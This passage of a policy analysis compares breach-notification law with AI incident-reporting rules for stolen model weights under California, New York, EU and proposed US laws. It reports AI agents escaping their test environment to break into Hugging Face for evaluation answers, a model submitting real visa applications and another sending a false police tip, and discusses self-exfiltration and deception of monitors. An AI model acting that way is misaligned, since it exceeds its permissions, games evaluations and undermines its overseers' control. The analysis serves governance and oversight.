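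None of these studies can isolate the effect of notification, because none compares hospitals that reported a breach with hospitals that concealed a similar one. Notification could still disrupt care indirectly, since reporting a large breach brings an OCR investigation, which may require new security measures, and badly designed measures might slow care down. But the same measures would presumably disrupt care just as much at a hospital that adopted them without reporting its breach.

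### How well each benefit is supported

The table ranks the claimed benefits from best to worst supported. The ranking is a judgement, and the second and third places are close.

| Claimed benefit | Support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that would have stayed secret become known | Well supported | Organisations obeying the law |
| Identity theft falls slightly | Plausible, with conflicting studies | Victims acting, fear of exposure, or both |
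| Telling a regulator reduces harm further | Plausible, from one study | The regulator acting, or fear of an investigation |
| Organisations invest more in security | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Fear of exposure |
| Notified victims lose less money | Unsupported since 2014 | Victims acting |
| Customers punish careless organisations | Largely unsupported | Customers having an alternative and using it |
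| Breaches become less frequent | Unsupported, though the counts can't rule it out | Fear of exposure |

The fall in identity theft is the most cited result and the hardest to apply to model weights. Nobody has measured how much of it came from people protecting themselves and how much came from companies improving their security. If nearly all of it came from people freezing their credit, a similar law for AI developers would not have that benefit. The low take-up of credit monitoring suggests that companies' behaviour played some role, but Kesari's results are evidence against this.

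The best-supported benefit of notification laws is that they bring breaches to light, even if many reports are late and some are never made. This benefit doesn't depend on victims. It may be more valuable for model weights than for health data, because governments and other developers currently have so little information about how often anyone tries to steal weights.

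## What AI laws require when model weights are stolen

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers and two bills that members of the US House drafted in the summer of 2026 have no such condition. The White House has also demanded since October that developers disclose incidents immediately, although the legal force of that demand is unclear.

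### California's injury condition

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury".
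- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

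California's clause on model weights is much harder to meet than the harm test for patient data that HHS abandoned in 2013. That test required a hospital to notify patients if it saw a significant risk of harm. Under California's clause, no risk of injury, however large, is enough to require a report. A hospital with a similar rule would not have to report the theft of a database of diagnoses until the theft had physically injured a patient.

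A developer would also struggle to find out that the condition had been met. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer can't see what it does. If the model helped somebody build a weapon two years later, investigators would have to trace the weapon to the model, then show that the help came from the stolen copy rather than the developer's own service. The theft would stay unreported in the meantime, and quite possibly permanently.

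Financial harm mostly falls outside the definition. Suppose a criminal gang steals a model and uses it to rob banks online, with gang members directing each attack. Nobody is injured, so the weight clause doesn't apply. The catastrophic risk clause probably doesn't apply either, even if the gang takes more than $1 billion, because gang members oversaw the model throughout.

Once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Read literally, the law does not apply this faster deadline to even a dangerous theft before someone is hurt, because the deadline covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft is not one until an injury has happened.

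The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain how a thief got in or which safeguard failed, and it may amend the report later but has no deadline for completing it. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 1 January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised summary of them each year, so California will have no equivalent of the health breach portal, which names organisations.

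*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, quotes a clause that sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. The clause applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that have trained a frontier model have the same duty to report, but the clause sets no fine for them.

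SB 53 also regulates weight security through safety frameworks. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to report any weight theft would therefore have to keep that promise, but developers can avoid this obligation by leaving the promise out.

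### What New York changed

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, and the 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to a theft that falls outside it.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, had a broader trigger. It covered the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, and unauthorised access to them. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

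This trigger was based on harm that might happen, much like the health rule's 2009 test. The theft of a leading model would plausibly have met it on the day of discovery. A developer could still have disputed this, since "demonstrable evidence" is a high standard and nobody knows what a thief intends. The developer's 72 hours would have started once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so it could not have waited for certainty.

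The earlier text also covered unauthorised *use* of a frontier model, subject to the same condition about risk. It might have covered the April 2026 incident in which outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, as well as some distillation campaigns, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by querying it. The clause on model weights that replaced it covers neither kind of incident.

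The maximum penalties in that text were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, far above California's $1 million.

The most likely reason for the change is that New York wanted its law to match California's. Kodama and Chen describe the final RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, apart from its faster reporting and its requirement for more detailed frameworks. Matching helps developers working in several states, who can follow one set of definitions, but it also spreads any weakness in California's definition. Ziosi (2026) makes the related point in *Trust but Verify* that how California puts its law into practice affects AI governance around the country and abroad.

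### Five days in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, treats weight theft differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Act's safety requirements cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

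A signatory that suffers a serious cybersecurity breach must report it to the European AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Kodama and Chen list the exfiltration of model weights as an example of such a breach. Separate deadlines cover the harm that may follow, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

The word "serious" is somewhat ambiguous. It clearly covers the theft of a full copy of a frontier model's weights. It is less clear whether a signatory must report an intruder who reached the servers holding the weights but may have copied nothing. The health rule settles such cases by presuming that improper access is a breach, but the Code's deadlines come with no equivalent presumption.

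The Code improves on the health rule by setting deadlines for updates. The developer must submit an updated report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. Change Healthcare's placeholder figure of 500 patients stood for three months because the health rule has no deadline for corrections. A developer that filed a similarly empty report in Europe would have to replace it.

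Signatories were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

### General rules on cyberattacks

Two American rules that are not specific to AI might also apply to a weight theft. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a flagship model would very likely be material to a company whose value depends on that model. It might not be material to a company like Google's parent, which earns most of its money elsewhere. The rule does not bind private companies, which until recently included several of the leading developers. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock market listing only in October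 2026.

The other is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It provides for companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Which companies and incidents it covers depends on CISA's rule. The version proposed in 2024 extended to most large companies in sectors that include information technology, so it would probably have covered a big AI developer. It still focused mainly on attacks that disrupt systems or expose data, and it did not distinguish the theft of a dangerous model from the theft of a customer database.

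### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

No confirmed theft of a frontier model has tested these triggers. The closest case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that they were its own.

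Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the shared state definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries. That left the category for deception, which has three conditions:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. That could count as deception, or the agents may simply have used every means available. Public accounts did not establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
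- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills on a contained task, and apparently did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to satisfy. The agents showed an alarming ability, but a long chain of further events lies between this break-in and 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

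A company's lawyers could defend silence on any of these points, and they need to win only one.

The weight clause covers access and copying, which are easier to define than deception, but its injury condition causes the same problem. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether such conditions are met until somebody has investigated, and that reporting is supposed to produce that information. They argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when no harm has occurred.

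California requires four pieces of information in a report, which an engineer could supply in an afternoon. This weakens the case for a high reporting threshold, although one does protect companies and a small state office from many trivial reports.

The European Code gives better grounds for a report on the Hugging Face incident. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which might include one that a signatory's own model commits against another company. It also allows 15 days to report serious harm to property. Either way, the decision would depend mainly on how serious the breach was and what it damaged, and nobody would have to decide whether the agents had been deceptive. But the incident happened a few weeks before European enforcement began, so a company that ignored the Code in July risked less than it would now.

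### The White House's demand

A much smaller incident prompted the federal government to act. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department over the spring and summer. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one online. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

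The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had unveiled days earlier, responded by telling developers to disclose any such incident at once and repair the damage promptly, according to an Axios report of 9 October that Hoefer cites. The task force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

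It is unclear what the government could do to a company that stayed silent. The task force is a group of advisers and officials, and its warnings do not carry fines. Stan relays a Bloomberg report that its first official meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. The task force builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. He has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding. A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand, since the government is an important customer and could create other problems for the company. But no statute would settle the matter, so a company deciding whether to reveal an embarrassing theft would be weighing political displeasure against commercial loss.

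It is also unclear whether the demand covers the theft of model weights. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as an order to report and fix "rogue behavior", which would not include a foreign spy copying a model's weights. Hoefer describes it more broadly, as covering incidents involving a developer's models, and this would include the theft.

The reporting system now being built should remove some of this doubt. At the October meeting, the task force assigned it to Emil Michael, a senior defence official. It is meant to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and breaches, which plainly include weight thefts. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). So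 more than a month after the demand, the standards were still unfinished, and developers were supposed to report immediately without settled rules on what to report. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

The task force's later recommendations lean towards encouraging companies to report. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a think tank's account that the task force urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also called for clearer and less duplicative reporting requirements. These proposals are mainly for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. A developer whose weights were stolen in such an attack might qualify, although the recommendation does not seem to have been written for that case.

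### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance introduces a distinction that matters for weight theft.

In a *control incident*, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits. In a *cybersecurity incident*, information or a computer system is the target of an attack. Hoefer explains that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, and that the two types of incident can overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

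The same loss of weights could therefore fall on either side:

| How the weights left | Likely category |
|---|---|
| An outside hacker or a dishonest employee copies them | Cybersecurity incident |
| An agent copies them out without any instruction to do so | Control incident |
| An outsider tricks an agent into copying them, for instance with instructions hidden in a document | Cybersecurity incident, since an adversary directed the agent |

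The consequences are the same in all three cases, because somebody outside the company may have a working copy. The developer may not know for weeks which one happened, so a sensible reporting form would let the developer describe the loss first and classify the cause later. The health rule works roughly this way, since a hospital's duty to notify does not depend on whether a burglar, a hacker or its own clerk took the records.

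The guidance was written for control incidents, so it offers little help to a developer whose weights were stolen by an ordinary hacker. It covers control incidents fairly thoroughly. According to the NSA (2026), it contains ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from them, including keeping tamper-proof logs, finding the root cause, and strengthening controls before restarting the system. The guidance also defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one, and it sets up channels for reporting them to the three agencies.

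It is unclear how much has to happen before an event counts as a control incident. According to Hoefer's account of the guidance, a control incident need not affect anyone outside the developer, but the NSA's press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". If an agent copied weights from one internal server to another against its instructions, the event would probably meet Hoefer's description but might not meet the NSA's.

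California's law could make federal guidance binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow that document, and if it does, failing to comply with the document violates state law. The October guidance is a poor candidate because it leaves out most thefts, but Michael's national standards might qualify.

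### Two bills without an injury condition

Two House bills would make weight theft reportable whether or not anybody had been hurt. The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Moran with a text dated 23 June. Its weight clause covers four things:

- Unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them.
- Attempted theft, if the developer reasonably judges that the attempt "had a credible prospect" of success.
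- Evidence that somebody has exfiltrated or materially compromised the weights.
- Behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to copy its own weights out of a testing environment, or to help somebody else do so.

The developer would have to report within seven days of when it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these events has occurred, or sooner if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Reports would go to the Secretary of Commerce and identify any suspected attacker, the method of attack and the safeguard that failed, as far as the developer knew them. The developer would have to send further reports as it learned more.

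Moran's bill also has a clause on near misses. It applies when a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. Suppose an intruder with a working password is one step away from the weights when a power cut at their end breaks the connection. The developer's defences did nothing to stop the theft, so the event would probably be reportable. If an automatic alarm had cut the intruder off at the same point, the developer would report the attempt only if it had a credible prospect of success. The developer makes that judgement about its own security, and if it is too optimistic, it would not report some close calls to the government.

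This bill defines weights as any parameters or other internal files that are enough to substantially reproduce the model or to use it. The definition would cover a thief who took most of a model, or who took it in pieces over several months. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers, with particular emphasis on their capabilities. It could then include a very capable model that took relatively little computation to train, whereas the state laws exclude any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

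The second bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Obernolte, with text dated 22 July. It copies California's weight clause almost word for word but omits the last seven words, which concern death and bodily injury. It makes the same cut in the clause on loss of control. The Hugging Face incident would have been much easier to classify under this version, because the agents had left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in.

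The FRONTIER Act has no clause on attempted theft. An intruder who reached the weights would trigger a report even without copying anything, but one who only reached a neighbouring server would not. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

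The table sets both bills beside the rules now in force. New York and Illinois share California's trigger.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for weight theft | Access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or injury | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | Access, theft or a credible attempt | Access, modification or exfiltration |
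| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 5 days | 7 days, or sooner if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | European AI Office | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Fines under the EU AI Act | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
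| Publication | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | No public list | None, but congressional leaders are informed | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |

Daily penalties make concealment much more expensive. A developer that reported a theft 30 days late could owe up to $60 million under Moran's bill and $30 million under the FRONTIER Act. In California, the same delay would probably count as one violation, capped at $1 million, and only if the theft had injured somebody. Even $60 million is modest for a company with billions in revenue, but it is enough to get a board's attention.

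### The same theft under each rule

Applying the triggers to particular cases shows their differences more clearly than comparing their wording. Whether a case meets a trigger is sometimes a judgement call, especially under the EU Code.

| What happened | State laws | EU Code | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the full weights, and nobody is known to be hurt | No report | Report | Report | Report |
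| An intruder reached the weights, but missing logs leave it unclear whether they copied them | No report | Probably report | Report | Report |
| An intruder came close to the weights and was stopped | No report | Unclear | Report if success was a credible prospect | No report |
| Outsiders used a restricted model but never reached its weights | No report | Unclear | Probably no report under the weight clause | Probably no report under the weight clause |
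| A stolen copy contributes to somebody's death | Report, once the developer learns of the link | Report, already due after the theft | Report, already due after the theft | Report, already due after the theft |

Experience with the health rule is most useful for the second row, because the rule's presumption already makes a hospital with missing logs notify patients. The two House bills reach a similar result more simply by making unauthorised access itself reportable, so a developer doesn't have to prove or disprove copying before it reports. The developer still needs to know that somebody had access, and missing logs can make that impossible to detect.

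### When the developer doesn't know

In California's law and both bills, the deadline depends on what the developer has discovered or has reason to believe, so it does not limit how long the developer takes to detect an incident. In another case that Anthropic disclosed in October, one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A duty to disclose immediately would have shortened the delay by a few days at most.

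Delays like this were common in 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A careful weight thief would be harder to notice than an agent that sends tips to the police.

The health rule's reasonable-diligence standard deals with part of this problem, because the reporting period can start before the organisation notices the breach. Neither SB 53 nor the two bills include such a standard. Under those texts, a developer that never reviewed its access logs could discover a year-old theft by accident and still report on time. Adding the standard would be a small change to the text, but regulators would then have to decide what counts as reasonable monitoring of model weights.

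The AI texts also leave out the health rule's provisions on contractors. Under HIPAA, a business associate must report a breach even if its contract does not mention reporting. California's reporting clause and both bills place the duty on the developer. If a thief took a copy of the weights held by a cloud company, these texts would not require the company to tell the developer, whose deadline would normally start only when it found out. A developer can require such notice in its contracts, as hospitals do.

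## Choosing a reporting threshold for model weights

The health rule's presumption of breach would work for model weights with some rewriting. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to the weights of a covered model unless it could show a low probability that anyone had obtained a usable copy. This rule would not settle which models to cover, what evidence should count, or whether developers should also report near misses, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

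### Why counting people doesn't work

A hospital may take months to count the patients affected by a breach, but that number doesn't change while it counts. Stolen model weights have no equivalent number, because the harm depends on what the thief does with them. A rival company might study a stolen model in private and harm only the developer, while a criminal gang might use the same model to attack hospitals in a dozen countries, or post it for anyone to download. The developer could have the same evidence in both cases on the day it discovers the theft, so no count made then could distinguish them.

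Duties borrowed from data protection law fail for a similar reason. They apply when an organisation loses personal data, and weights are not records about anyone. A developer would probably have to report the theft of a few hundred users' chat logs, but it might not have to report the theft of a complete frontier model if nothing else was taken. A model may have memorised some personal details from its training text, and a lawyer could argue that this brings the weights under the law. But the duty would then depend on those details, and it would not cover the theft of a dangerous model trained on carefully cleaned text.

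This gap already matters for other AI incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that most reported cases of AI agents hacking outside systems exposed no personal data. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other places that have no frontier developer of their own, and finds that incident reporting mostly runs through channels that governments set up for other purposes. Reporting duties therefore tend to fall on companies that use AI in their products, such as a bank with a chatbot, and the bank would have no way of knowing that someone had stolen the chatbot's underlying model.

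### What could replace the headcount

A model's dangerous capabilities are the closest match to what a reporting threshold should measure. The theft of a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is more urgent than the theft of a translation model. But capabilities are hard to establish, especially while a model is still in training. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that when the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. RAND also suggested that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. A reporting rule could similarly cover a new model until its developer has shown that it lacks the listed capabilities.

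Training computation is much easier to establish. The developer knows the figure before any theft and can't easily dispute it afterwards. But it is only a rough guide to danger. Using published estimates, Schwab and colleagues placed the French developer Mistral below California's threshold of 10^26 operations as of July 2026, so a theft of its best model at that time would have fallen outside the state's definition even if it had led to deaths. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide over time. A safer rule would cover every model above the threshold automatically and let a regulator add models below it that have worrying capabilities.

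How much of the model the thief took also matters. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. This seems right, since a model missing a large piece generally won't work. But a thief could get the whole file by taking a twentieth of it on each of twenty nights. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU AI Act that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents when each is below the threshold. A rule for weights should treat such losses as one event and base the threshold on whether the thief now has enough to use the model or substantially reproduce it.

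A developer should not have to report the theft of weights it has already published. RAND reasons that once a model is public, nobody gains anything by guarding particular copies of it. This exemption should cover only the published weights, not a newer version that the developer has kept private. Some developers will want it to cover any closed model that is barely better than a published one. They may be able to make that claim more often in future, since CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports researchers' view that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. But somebody would have to compare the two models and predict what a thief could do with the closed one but not the published one, and a developer that wanted to hide a theft would be tempted to conclude that the difference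 was small.

The thief's identity affects how urgent a report is, but it is a poor condition for requiring one, because the developer often won't know it. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an earlier version of the company's safety policy, whose security standard was supposed to stop attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The policy excluded insiders who were sophisticated or working for a state. A reporting rule with the same exclusion would leave out the thieves that a government most needs to hear about, though the exclusion may be an honest limit on a promise about security.

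So the rule should specify in advance which models it covers, based on capability and computation, and exempt weights that are already public. The assessment after an intrusion should consider the amount taken and the thief's identity.

### Rewriting the four factors

Fisher Phillips' *How to Analyze a HIPAA Breach* notes that HHS adopted its four-factor assessment in 2013 partly to make notification decisions more objective. Each factor has a rough equivalent for model weights.

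An organisation deciding whether to report a breach of patient data begins with how sensitive the information is and how easily someone could identify the patients. A developer would consider which model and which files were exposed. The finished weights of its strongest model matter most. A checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, may be almost as valuable if it comes from late in the run, but nearly worthless if it comes from the first week. The value of files that contain only small adjustments to another model depends on whether the thief can get that model too. The test should exclude research ideas because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, an outsider can pick some of them up from a glimpse of a screen. It should include tampering because, according to SecurityWeek, an intruder may want to alter the weights without taking them.

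The next factor is who gained access. A hospital has a better case for not notifying if the records went to another organisation bound by HIPAA. The nearest equivalent for weights might be an engineer at the developer's cloud provider who has a contractual duty of secrecy, opens the wrong directory by mistake and reports it. An employee with a job offer from a competitor deserves much less trust. If the developer can't tell who gained access, that should count in favour of reporting.

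The hardest part will usually be determining whether anyone copied the weights. HHS's 2016 guidance, *Ransomware and HIPAA*, lists evidence that can help a hospital, such as which malware the attackers used, what it was programmed to do, and whether it tried to send data to the attackers' servers. A developer can also look for unusually large outbound transfers, because the weights are large. Anthropic described controls that limit how much data can leave the systems holding its models and block unusual traffic, although in 2025 it still called these controls preliminary.

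Outgoing-traffic logs are better evidence that a theft happened than that it didn't. If a terabyte left for an unknown address during the intrusion, the developer can be fairly sure the weights were stolen. If almost nothing left, a full copy over the network is unlikely. But traffic well below the size of the model doesn't rule out a theft, because Brown and colleagues found that a thief could make the stolen copy much smaller than the original, cutting the transfer from months to days. Network logs also don't record someone walking out with a drive, and an intruder who controlled the server may have altered them. The developer should be able to rely on its logs as evidence that no theft happened only if they cover the whole intrusion, were kept where the intruder couldn't reach them, and show very little data leaving.

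Brown and colleagues also recommend forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that would help a developer recognise a stolen copy if one turned up. A watermark could prove an earlier assessment wrong, although it can't show that nothing was taken. A developer that decided not to report should have to reopen the decision if a watermark proves its assessment wrong.

The last factor is how far the organisation has reduced the risk. A hospital can sometimes show this by recovering a laptop or getting a reliable recipient's assurance that the records are gone. Neither would help a developer much, because a recovered drive is reassuring only if forensic analysis shows that nobody copied its contents, and a frontier model is so valuable that almost anyone's assurance would be doubtful. In practice, this factor depends on whether the copy is encrypted and the keys are safe.

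Arnold and Llerena raise a problem that applies to any test of this kind. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, and nobody sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do them badly or not at all. The presumption deals with skipped assessments, because a developer that doesn't do one has to report. HHS addresses bad assessments by requiring them to be thorough, in good faith and reasonable in their conclusions. A regulator could hold developers to the same standard, but would need to see the assessments to enforce it.

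### Encryption when the model has to run

An exemption for encrypted copies makes sense for weights in storage but not for weights in use, and HHS's guidance on ransomware illustrates the difference. A hospital doesn't have to notify anyone if somebody steals a laptop that has full-disk encryption and was shut down. But if the laptop is on and its user clicks on a malicious link, the laptop decrypts each file the malware opens, just as it would for the user. HHS treats those files as unprotected and presumes a breach.

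Disk encryption doesn't protect the weights on a server that is answering users' questions, just as it doesn't protect the data on a laptop that is switched on. The exemption would therefore cover backups and stored checkpoints, but not the copies in daily use. Exempting any company with encrypted disks would be close to having no rule.

The exemption for encrypted weights should also end if the key later leaks, since a thief can keep an encrypted file for years at almost no cost. It should excuse the developer only from an urgent report. The thief got past the developer's controls, and a regulator could learn from how they did it, so the developer should still record the theft with a line in a periodic log.

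### Three incidents under three triggers

The incidents in this table are invented, and each involves an unreleased model that the rule covers. The injury trigger resembles California's. The credible-attempt trigger covers access, theft and serious attempts, and resembles the one in Representative Moran's bill. The presumption is the adapted test described above.

| What happened | Injury trigger | Credible-attempt trigger | Presumption of breach |
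|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder could read the weights for nine days, and investigators find no trace of copying | No report | Report | Report, unless complete logs make copying unlikely |
| A departing employee takes an encrypted checkpoint and never had the key | No report | Probably report | Exempt while the key is safe |
| An outsider copies the full weights, and nobody is known to be hurt | No report | Report | Report |

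The injury trigger produces no needless reports here because it produces no reports, even of the confirmed theft.

The credible-attempt trigger probably covers all three incidents, though the employee's case is slightly uncertain because a lawyer could argue that files nobody can decrypt are not usable weights. Some reports will turn out to be false alarms. For example, the developer would have to report the nine-day intruder, who may have been looking for payroll records and never noticed the weights. The trigger also misses attempts that the developer wrongly considers hopeless.

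The word "credible" is still necessary. HIPAA's security regulation defines a security incident as attempted or successful unauthorised access, among other things, and a large company may see attempts every day. HHS requires hospitals to have procedures for handling these incidents, but hospitals have to notify patients and the government only if there has been a breach. A rule that made developers report every attempt on their systems would mostly produce reports of failed logins.

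Under the presumption, whether the developer must report the intruder depends on its logs. It does not have to report if the logs are complete for all nine days and show almost no data leaving, but it does if two days are missing, even though the intruder may have copied nothing. A developer can avoid many of these needless reports by keeping better logs. The presumption also does not require a report about the employee with the encrypted checkpoint, or about an intruder whom the security team stopped one server short of the weights, although a regulator would learn a good deal about the developer's defences from either incident.

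The best arrangement is probably to combine the presumption with a periodic log. The presumption would determine what needs an urgent report. The developer would log credible attempts, encrypted losses and the assessments behind any decision not to report, and file the log every few months. The health rule similarly divides breaches between prompt reports and a yearly log, but it does so by the number of people affected. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reporting for less urgent matters, because it is cheaper for companies and leaves them free to deal with the incident first.

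### The dispute over breadth

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, would make model theft reportable and also base reporting on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends adding near misses to mandatory reporting. The brief notes that, according to California officials, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta could find no AI break-out that had clearly met it. The state learns little from a reporting rule that none of the year's best-known incidents clearly triggered.

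Research on other dangerous industries offers some support for collecting reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries, and its working definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, drew on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. He proposed that developers write a "national security case" arguing that each system is safe to release, and report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in that case.

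Ortega's trigger would cover many weight thefts. If a developer's case relies on filters that stop users from getting help with weapons, a stolen copy without the filters weakens that case. But the developer writes the case, and a vaguer one would mean that fewer events count as incidents. His proposal also applies only to systems the developer has released to the public, and a thief may well prefer an unreleased one.

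The main argument on the other side comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It makes three relevant objections:

- Broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones.
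- If definitions are vague, companies will interpret them differently and their reports won't be comparable.
- Mandatory reporting of near misses could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily, which the Forum considers the better channel for them.

Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the objections are reasonable.

Health care breach reports have overloaded OCR, which investigates almost none of the small breaches. But it investigates every large one, and it received 742 reports of those in 2024. If each of the twelve AI companies with published safety policies filed a report every week, they would file 624 a year, which is fewer than that. Reports about model weights would take more expertise to read than reports about stolen laptops, and a small state office might struggle with several hundred. But if a company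 had serious intrusions near its weights to report every week, somebody in government ought to know. The risk of overload is therefore a strong reason not to require reports of every anomaly, but only a weak objection to requiring reports of weight thefts and credible attempts.

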